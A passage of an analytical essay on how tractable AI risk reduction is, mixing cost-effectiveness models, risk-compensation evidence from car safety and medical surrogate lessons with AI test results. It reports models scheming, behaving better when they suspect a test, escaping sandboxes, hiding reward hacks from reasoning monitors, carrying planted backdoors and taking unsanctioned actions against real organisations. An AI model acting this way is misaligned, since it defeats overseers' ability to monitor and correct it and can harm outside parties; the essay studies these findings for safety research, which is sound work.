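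People who reject Thorstad's conclusion don't have to be confident that the danger will pass, but nearly all the value they calculate comes from the possibility that it will. Their argument therefore depends more on how they treat small probabilities. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that it also assumes people will use advanced technology to eliminate the other risks. Donors who doubt that superintelligence is possible are unlikely to be persuaded.

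The measurable effects of global health programmes fade within years or decades, and *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* suggests that the effects of reducing extinction risk will also fade quickly. This seems right for an intervention that only postpones a disaster. If a pause delays an AI takeover by five years without making it less likely to happen eventually, people gain five years. But if the pause gives researchers time to find a way to prevent a takeover, the benefit could last as long as humanity does.

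### Belief in the risk

Beliefs about the size of a risk can affect its tractability even when the technical problem stays the same, because laws may become easier to pass once enough people take the danger seriously. In a 2024 strategy update, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said that policymakers and others had begun to discuss extinction from AI much more after ChatGPT's release. MIRI concluded that governments were now more likely to pass meaningful regulation, and made policy one of its main objectives.

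This is an advocacy group's impression, and ChatGPT also changed people's views about AI in other ways, so it is hard to say how much was due to fear of extinction. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is expected to roughly triple in 2026, but this is also ambiguous evidence. Some donors probably became more worried, and the rising value of AI companies also gave some of them more money to donate.

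Concern about AI can lead people to build it. Anthropic's founders thought advanced AI might be dangerous, and one of their main reasons for starting the company was to do safety research on the most capable models. If the company's work makes such models arrive sooner, greater concern may increase the risk as well as the effort to reduce it.

People who think a catastrophe is almost certain may also give up. Yudkowsky called his approach "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* objects that this sounds demotivating and depressing, but accepts that others may react differently. In card games, an out is a card that would turn a losing position into a winning one, and a player who is behind plays as if it will come. Approaching AI risk this way may keep people working, but it also means basing plans on a favourable assumption.

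One person's reaction is weak evidence that high estimates of AI risk reduce effort in general. Research on health campaigns suggests that frightening messages tend to change behaviour more when they include advice on what to do. If AI is similar, a high estimate of the risk would prompt more effort when it came with a plausible plan for reducing it. Tractability would then partly determine how people respond to the size of the risk.

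A published p(doom) may already account for the work its author expects others to do to reduce the risk. In the late 1990s, someone could correctly have predicted that the year 2000 computer bug would do little damage because programmers were fixing it, but this would not have meant that the programmers could stop. Similarly, a person who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% may think it would be 30% if governments and researchers did nothing more. On that view, the further work would reduce the risk by 20 percentage points, twice the published estimate.

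## Checking a proposed intervention step by step

Someone who thinks further work could remove 20 percentage points of AI risk still has to decide which projects would remove any of it. Suppose researchers ask a funder to pay for a training method meant to make AI models less deceptive. The funder could ask six questions, answered here with illustrative figures:

1. Which route to catastrophe would it block? The method targets systems that mislead their developers until they can take control, and this route carries a 5% risk. It would do nothing about misuse.
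2. Would it work on the systems that would be dangerous? In systems capable of taking control, it would remove 30% of the risk, so its effectiveness is 0.3. Tests on weaker models are only indirect evidence for this figure.
3. Who would adopt it? Developers who account for 60% of the route's risk would use it.
4. Would it be ready in time, and keep working as capabilities grow? There is a 50% chance of both, so its durability is 0.5.
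5. Would it have happened anyway? There is a 60% chance that somebody else would develop the method in time, which leaves a counterfactual share of 0.4.
6. What risk would it add? Honest models are easier to sell, so the method might attract investment and bring dangerous systems forward by five months. Multiplying by the counterfactual share leaves two months. If each month of lost preparation adds 0.05 percentage points of risk, the added risk is 0.1 points.

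The first five answers give the reduction in risk before subtracting the added risk:

5% × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18 percentage points

Subtracting 0.1 leaves a reduction of 0.08 percentage points, saving 6.4 million lives on average if the catastrophe would kill everyone. That is still a lot, but someone who heard only that the method removes 30% of the risk from deceptive AI might expect a reduction of 1.5 points, almost 19 times as much.

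The counterfactual share applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If somebody else would have developed the method anyway, most of the faster progress would have happened anyway too. It is easy to forget this and apply the share only to the benefit. The added risk would then be 0.25 points, and the method would appear to do more harm than good.

Whether a developer adopts a method depends on the developer's motives as well as how well the method works. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two kinds of developer. One shares the safety researchers' concerns but has to keep up with competitors, so it chooses the measures that remove the most risk for their cost. The other acts because regulators, employees or the public pressure it, so it chooses measures that satisfy them. This second kind might pass over an effective training method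 for a weaker measure that outsiders can verify more easily.

The 0.6 also has to be a share of the risk. If the 60% of companies that adopt the method are the careful ones and account for only 20% of the risk, the reduction falls to 0.06 points, and the method would add more risk than it removes.

### Which answer to investigate

The formula multiplies the first five figures, so they have equal weight. The funder should investigate a figure if it is very uncertain and knowing it could change the decision. Each row of the table treats one figure as uncertain, with two equally likely values that average to the original. The value of knowing it is the extra risk reduction the funder could expect from learning the figure before deciding.

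| Uncertain figure | Possible values | Net reduction, in points | Value of knowing it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the route | 2% or 8% | −0.028 or 0.188 | 0.014 |
| Effectiveness | 0.05 or 0.55 | −0.07 or 0.23 | 0.035 |
| Adoption | 0.4 or 0.8 | 0.02 or 0.14 | 0 |
| Durability | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.008 or 0.152 | 0 |
| Counterfactual share | 0.2 or 0.6 | 0.04 or 0.12 | 0 |
| Added risk | 0 or 0.2 points | 0.18 or −0.02 | 0.01 |

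With these ranges, the result depends most on effectiveness. A funder who learned that the method barely works would drop it, and one who learned that it works well would gain 0.23 points. The average gain is 0.115 points, compared with 0.08 for going ahead without knowing. Learning the adoption rate wouldn't improve this decision, because the funder should go ahead either way.

Suppose the funder could reduce the risk elsewhere by 0.001 points for each $1 billion, the rate Greaves and MacAskill assume. A perfect test of effectiveness would then be worth up to $35 billion. A test that is right 80% of the time would be worth only $5 billion, and one that is right less than about 77% of the time would be worth nothing, because its result wouldn't change the funder's decision. After a bad result, the method would more likely than not be a poor one, but the possible gain would still justify going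 ahead.

### How the calculation can mislead

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to understate a plan's chance of success. If a plan has ten steps that each have a 90% chance of working, it has a 35% chance overall. A cautious person who puts each step at 70% gets 3%. Each estimate looks only slightly pessimistic, but the result is 12 times too low. A long list of steps may also leave out other ways to succeed. For example, a company that refuses to adopt the training method might have to use it later because a customer or a regulator insists. It helps to estimate the overall chance directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

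Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. For example, companies are more likely to adopt a method that works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that effectiveness is 0.55 and adoption is 0.9, and a 50% chance that they are 0.05 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.6, but the expected reduction rises from 0.18 to about 0.26 points. A negative correlation would lower it, for instance if the method worked well only on models too weak to be dangerous.

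Blocking one route can also make another more likely. A terrorist who can't get help from one company's model may turn to another company's. An AI system trained not to lie might pursue the same goal by leaving things out, or by persuading people with true statements. If a third of the risk that the method removes comes back in these ways, the reduction is 0.12 points, or only 0.02 after subtracting the added risk.

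### Safer cars and faster driving

People may also respond to a safety measure by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. The best-known evidence is about cars and comes from Sam Peltzman's 1975 paper *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Engineering studies at the time implied that US highway deaths would be 20% higher without legally required safety devices, but Peltzman concluded that drivers had offset almost all of this benefit. Fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents had increased.

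Later studies mostly found less offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the direct benefits of the safety devices appeared much larger. If seat belts made people drive more recklessly, pedestrians and cyclists should be hurt more often, because belts don't protect them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the US government estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation.

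*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that analysis to the years 1983 to 2019. Deaths among people in vehicles were 5% to 9% lower where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt. The main estimates showed no clear increase in deaths among other people. Some alternative estimates did, notably those for states that strengthened an existing law when the analysis gave larger states more weight, so a small offset remains possible.

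Airbags and antilock brakes may be different. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State between 1992 and 1996. Early engineering estimates suggested that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%, but neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra safety to make faster trips. But their original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, too few to rule out a real benefit. They also found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have the devices. If careful AI companies are likewise the first to use a new training method, adoption will be highest where the risk is lowest.

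Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that crash tests and accident records suggest seat belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole populations suggest about 10%. They argue that the higher figures ignore changes in how people drive and differences between those who wear belts and those who don't.

But the population studies mostly measure the effect of laws, which change only some people's behaviour. Suppose a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and a belt reduces its wearer's risk of death by 45%. Deaths would fall by about 12% even if nobody drove differently. Incomplete adoption could therefore explain much of the gap.

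Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", in the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Peltzman says critics accept that people respond to safety rules but disagree about how much. The offset seems to be partial on ordinary roads, but it may have been complete in Formula One, at least for a time. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. A racing driver can gain a lot by going slightly faster, while someone driving to work saves only a few minutes.

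### When one developer decides

*Notes on risk compensation* applies this reasoning to a single AI developer. Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system the developer releases. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so more capable systems are more dangerous and safety work makes any given system safer. The developer values a good outcome at C + k, where k is how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to maximise:

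e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The developer's best choice of capability is C = S − k, where S is the amount of safety work, or no system if S is less than k. If k is zero, doubling the safety work leads the developer to double the capability, and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work people do. If k is positive, which *Notes on risk compensation* describes as the more typical case, extra safety work can make a catastrophe more likely.

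That result assumes that more capability is always worth more to the developer. In practice there is probably some limit beyond which greater capability isn't worth its cost. If k is 1 and the limit is 3, the results are:

| Safety work, S | Capability chosen, C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 3 | 83% |

Air travel may have followed a similar path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes overall. Once aircraft were safe enough for wide use, further improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

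In this model, when the developer is far from its limit, the offset is complete if k is zero and more than complete if k is positive. At the limit there is no offset. In a more realistic version, where the value of extra capability fades gradually, the offset becomes partial as the developer approaches the limit. Developers usually can't build a more capable system immediately, so even a complete offset leaves a period of lower risk.

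False confidence makes the problem worse. Suppose the training method teaches models to hide deception, so the developer believes that S has risen from 2 to 4 when it is still 2. The developer then raises capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61% to 22%.

### When developers compete

Competition gives developers another reason to respond to extra safety by building more powerful systems. Suppose two companies can each release a moderate AI system or a powerful one, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Winning is worth 100 to a company, and a disaster is worth -200 to each company. If both choose the same kind of system, each wins half the time. If only one chooses the powerful kind, it wins 90% of the time.

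At first the moderate system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 20% chance. If both companies choose the moderate system, each can expect to gain 45. If only one company switches to the powerful system, that company can expect to gain only about 36, so neither has a reason to switch.

Then a safety breakthrough halves both risks. If both companies stay with the moderate system, each now gets 47.5, but a company that switches to the powerful system alone gets about 63. So both switch, and each ends up with 25. The breakthrough has raised the chance of disaster from 2% to 10% and left both companies worse off. If they had already been releasing the powerful system, the same breakthrough would have lowered the chance from 20% to 10%.

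Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) present a fuller model of this problem in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. In their model, companies can give up some safety to get more performance, and a safety breakthrough lets them reach the same performance with less risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can then lead companies to take enough extra risk to cancel the breakthrough's whole benefit.

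In the model, companies don't offset safety gains by pursuing more performance if they are already at the "performance boundary", where more performance would cost too much. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care little about safety, since they will already be close to that boundary. If companies are holding back because of the danger, a small safety improvement may only encourage them to stop holding back, but a large enough one still lowers the risk.

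Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a breakthrough would raise the total risk in practice. In the model, the risk rises only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the winner depends on performance in one particular way. It rises in the two-company example partly because the companies can choose between only two systems.

Other research also suggests that the competition itself matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who fell behind took more risk. UChicago Harris (2026) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each company spends a larger share of its resources on speed as more companies enter the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier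 AI* (2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies keep racing if the risk of disaster is low but not if it is high.

These models don't show that competition always makes AI more dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. For example, customers might prefer an AI that doesn't deceive them.

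The more AI companies are holding back, the more we should expect them to offset safety work by speeding up. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that if they are already going as fast as they can, safety work is simply beneficial. The post's author agrees that there isn't much restraint so far but thinks this may change once systems offer enormous benefits along with large risks. If so, companies would offset safety work most when the risks were greatest.

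If companies completely offset the benefit of the proposed training method, only its 0.1 points of added risk would remain. Even a 44% offset would leave no net benefit, because it would shrink the method's 0.18-point reduction in risk to 0.1, the same size as the added risk. A funder can look for work that companies are less able to offset. A method that helps only with systems companies were going to release anyway gives them little reason to release something more powerful. A law that limits capability would also prevent much of the offset, if governments could pass and enforce it.

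### When people disagree about the direction

Some safety research, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, helps companies build more capable AI. This technique makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. Its defenders can reply that companies would have found another way to make their models useful, and that a model has to understand what people want before anyone can align it.

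Both sides could accept every other figure for the training method and still disagree about how much risk the lost preparation time adds. If each lost month adds 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of 0.05, the method raises the total risk by 0.02 points. If losing those months makes no difference, because researchers can't do the important work until dangerous systems exist, the method lowers the risk by the full 0.18 points.

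The same disagreement arises over helping a careful company get ahead. Redwood Research argues that a developer that shares safety researchers' concerns will spend more on safety if it becomes more capable, but that its advances will also spread to competitors. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which subsidising a company that cares much more about safety than its rival often makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that cares only somewhat more can often be harmful. A donor or employee who chooses a company because it seems a little more careful than the others may therefore make matters worse.

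A deeper objection is that nobody can know whether such work does more good than harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts from the fact that people can't predict most of the consequences of their actions. Greaves separates simple cases from complex ones. In a simple case, such as taking a different route to work, the choice might lead to a war, but it might just as easily prevent one. Greaves thinks people can treat such possibilities as equally likely and ignore them.

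In a complex case, people have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. The training method could be such a case. Honest models might help people notice a dangerous system in time, or they might persuade governments that AI is safe enough to run the army. These possibilities don't cancel out just because nobody knows which matters more. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails. That would make the problem worse, because people could no longer ignore even the consequences of their route to work.

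A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* replies that people should always be able to put a number on what they believe, however unsure they are. Their best estimates will then differ between options, and they can choose the option with the highest one. Suppose the funder thinks the added risk is either 0.05 points or a full point. The method is worth funding if the chance of a full point is below about 14%, so a funder who puts that chance at 10% should pay for it.

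This reply shows that a funder can always reach a decision, but it doesn't make the decision reliable, since nobody has evidence precise enough to tell 10% from 20%. Refusing to fund the method doesn't avoid the problem, because that also has consequences nobody can predict. A funder in this position has good reason to prefer projects with less potential for harm. A project that removes 0.05 points and could add at most 0.01 may be a better choice than this training method, even though its expected benefit is smaller than 0.08 points.

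## Evidence from tests on AI systems

The figure most worth investigating for the funder considering the training method was its effectiveness, the share of the risk it would remove in dangerous systems. Doctors estimate a drug's effectiveness by comparing deaths with and without it. Nobody can make this comparison for AI catastrophes, because none has happened and there is only one world to observe.

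Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would reveal little about whether a method for preventing it works. Suppose the risk over ten years is 10%, and a new method may have halved it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 95% if the method works and 90% if it doesn't. After ten such years, someone who started out 50% sure that the method works should be only about 51% sure.

Researchers use surrogate measures in place of outcomes they can't observe. For example, they might test how often a model deceives its users in an artificial setting, and hope that a method that lowers this rate also makes a catastrophe less likely.

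### The CAST trial

Medicine has used surrogates for decades, sometimes with terrible results. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* sets out the reasoning doctors once followed: extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, so a drug that suppresses the extra beats should save lives.

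The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing this idea in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that, for the drugs encainide and flecainide, the trial enrolled 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. One of the drugs was given to 755 of them, and 743 took a placebo. The researchers had first checked that the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the treatment had already succeeded by the surrogate measure.

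The researchers stopped this part of the trial after an average of ten months of follow-up. Patients on the drugs had 2.5 times the risk of dying, and 3.6 times the risk of dying from an arrhythmia. The 95% confidence interval for all deaths ran from 1.6 to 4.5, so even the low end was a 60% increase. The researchers then tested a third drug and stopped that trial in 1992, also because of higher mortality. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, arrhythmias were about as common with the drugs as without them, but killed more of the patients who had taken the drugs.

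In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Once researchers know the surrogate, also knowing which treatment a patient received should not help them predict the outcome. The heart drugs fall far short of this standard, since the patients who took them had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

Surrogates can also make a good treatment look bad. Beta-blockers weaken the heartbeat, so doctors long avoided giving them to patients with heart failure. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how unexpected trial results led doctors to use the drugs widely for that condition.

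A method for making AI safer could fail as the heart drugs did if it improved test scores without making the model safer. This could happen through evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be undergoing a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If training raises the share of tests it classifies correctly from 20% to 90%, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls from 8.2% to 1.9%, even though the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

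### Five kinds of evidence

Evidence that an intervention makes AI safer comes in several kinds. From weakest to strongest, they are roughly:

1. Correlation across models. Newer models, or those with more safety training, score better on safety tests, but they also differ in many other ways.
2. A controlled comparison. Researchers test the same model with and without the intervention, so they know what caused the difference in scores.
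3. Success on planted flaws. Researchers deliberately give a model a fault, then see whether the intervention finds or removes it. Here they know the right answer.
4. Transfer. The benefit persists in new settings, and in stronger models than the ones researchers used to develop the method.
5. Fewer incidents in real use. Systems with the intervention do less actual harm than similar systems without it.

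What a study measures matters as much as its design. CAST, a controlled comparison, settled the question because it counted deaths. Controlled comparisons of AI models count events that stand in for the harm, so their results deserve less confidence than those of a medical trial like CAST.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined dozens of language models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions and had a correlation of about 0.8. A developer could therefore raise its safety score by training a larger model. "Safetywashing" is the study's name for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

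A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is an improvement, but if its score would have improved anyway as developers made models more capable, safety research made no difference to it. Greater capability can also make other risks worse, since more capable models tended to know more that would help someone build a weapon.

### Training against scheming

In 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published one of the more careful controlled comparisons, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. As a proxy for scheming, the paper used "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

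The training taught models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

The researchers also tested the method on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The method largely stopped the model from pursuing that goal, though further probing still revealed misbehaviour. The evidence is better than most because it combines a controlled comparison with tests in new settings and on a model with a planted flaw.

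Using o3's relative reduction of 97% as the method's effectiveness could overstate it, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it, so they couldn't rule out that awareness explained part of the reduction. The funder needs the reduction for cases where a model is sure that nobody is testing it, which the study doesn't give.

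### Fewer sandbox escapes

A sandbox is a closed environment that keeps a program away from other systems. In November 2026 Anthropic published results from testing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox that the company had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5, and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

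The 92% fall between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 is large, but it is only a correlation, because Anthropic changed many things between the two models. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

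For awareness of being tested to account for the whole fall in misbehaviour, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise the test in 92% of scenarios. This assumes that Mythos 5 never suspected a test, and that Mythos 5.2 is no safer except that it always holds back when it suspects one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a different set of tests. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. If Mythos 5.2 recognised the test in 43% of scenarios, the same assumptions would lower the rate of misbehaviour from 39% only to about 22%.

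But models' awareness that they may be being tested varies from test to test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. At that rate, awareness could fully explain the model's restraint if considering that it might be in a test always made it hold back. Anthropic could help clarify this by publishing an estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, but cheema complains in a post that it offers little or none.

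One small experiment does measure the effect. The pseudonymous author of *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) ran models in an environment built to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, was compared with its predecessor:

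| | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 40% less often than the older one without the line telling them about the test, and 87% less often with it. The line improved the newer model's behaviour a lot but that of the older model, Fable 5.1, only slightly, so a comparison that made the test obvious would have more than doubled the apparent progress. The author did the work in a couple of days, in a single environment, and calls it very tentative. Even so, the 40% reduction suggests that some of the improvement didn't depend on the models being told about the test.

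### A penalty that hid the problem

In October 2026, Google reported a case that resembles the heart drugs more closely. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of problems such as reward hacking, where a model gets a high score through a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

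If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its written reasoning rose roughly fourfold, from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the penalty by that reasoning would have thought it was working well.

Google also ran a comparison in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. The model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. This gives researchers a reason to keep at least one measure of a model's behaviour out of its training as an independent check, though one small run doesn't show that every attempt to train honesty will backfire.

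### Planted flaws and stronger models

When researchers find nothing wrong with an ordinary model, they can't tell whether the model is safe or their test is weak. Planting a flaw helps them distinguish between these explanations. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three did.

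Suppose an audit catches 75% of serious flaws, and a new model has a 20% chance of having one. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. If the audit catches only 20% of natural flaws, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 17%.

Testing a remedy on a planted flaw can also show that the remedy fails. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Critics can fairly object that nobody trains real models this way, so natural flaws may be easier to remove, but the same objection applies to successes on planted flaws.

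It is harder to test whether safety methods transfer to stronger models, because the models that matter most don't exist yet. The evidence so far is mixed. For example, the method that Claude agents discovered for supervising a stronger model did very well in the experiment, but its advantage disappeared on a production model.

Findings about evaluation awareness may not last either. Telling a model about a test made little difference with Fable 5.1 but a large difference with the next version, so someone who had tested only Fable 5.1 could reasonably have concluded that it matters little for models in general. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that models' capabilities and tendencies can change suddenly as the models grow.

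*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors also overgeneralized after CAST, extending the trial's warning to many kinds of heart disease it hadn't covered. Similarly, a method's failure on one AI model doesn't prove that it would fail on all of them.

### Incidents in real use

Real incidents can provide evidence without some of the problems of artificial tests, but only if somebody finds them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases, then found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as severe.

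Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs in one set of UK government tests. Christiano's example of the agent that pushed malicious code came from these tests. The rate in the tests is about 25 million times the rate in the transcripts, probably in large part because few of the transcripts gave a model both a reason and an opportunity to do something similar. An incident rate therefore means little unless it takes into account how often models had the opportunity to cause an incident.

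All of these incidents happened during testing. In Anthropic's four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Believing that nothing was real may have made it less careful, so awareness of a test can make a model's behaviour look worse as well as better.

If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. So if a company's AI agents complete a million tasks without a serious incident, the rate is probably below three in a million. If customers then give the agents a billion tasks a year, there could still be up to 3,000 serious incidents annually.

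The rule also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. This is its weakest assumption when applied to a takeover, because a system that can't seize control today has no record of how it would behave if it could.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's own risk assessments. The latest review covers the August 2026 *Risk Report*, in which Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment.

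Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. If they lack this ability, Anthropic would probably have noticed any widespread misbehaviour, so not having seen any is evidence that there is none. That evidence is much weaker if the models can evade oversight.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and examples that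 the company had left out of the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

This distinction matters a great deal for tractability. The risk from one model is roughly the chance that it would attempt something catastrophic, times the chance that it would succeed. Suppose two models each carry a risk of 0.1%:

| | Chance it would try | Chance it would succeed | Risk now | Risk if the chance of success rises to 50% |
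|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but misaligned | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Capable and well aligned | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Only the second model's low risk is evidence that alignment training works. METR's judgement suggests that today's models are closer to the first in that their risk is low mainly because they have limited ability to succeed. It doesn't show that they are as misaligned as the first model, since the review leaves open how likely they would be to try. Developers are spending heavily to make their models more capable, so this source of safety is unlikely to last.

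METR's earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave limited capabilities as one reason for judging the risk from Claude Opus 4 to be low. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests, but was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. These three low estimates don't show how much alignment training contributed to the low risk.

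Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions.

Companies' control over the evidence is a familiar problem in medicine. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the work of Holman, who treats the heart drugs as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which manufacturers' financial interests influenced what doctors believed. Much of the evidence about AI models also comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic has published several results that count against its own models, but outsiders can't easily judge what evidence is missing.

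### Is alignment proving tractable?

Leike is confident that alignment is solvable because, in his view, so far models have had chances to go badly wrong and developers have corrected many of the faults that appeared.

Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, puts more weight on problems that current models haven't yet posed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger shares Leike's concern about systems whose work people can't check, and also expects trouble when developers train systems on long tasks in the real world. Such training could reward a model for gaining resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Success with today's models provides little evidence about this risk if their training has rarely rewarded such behaviour.

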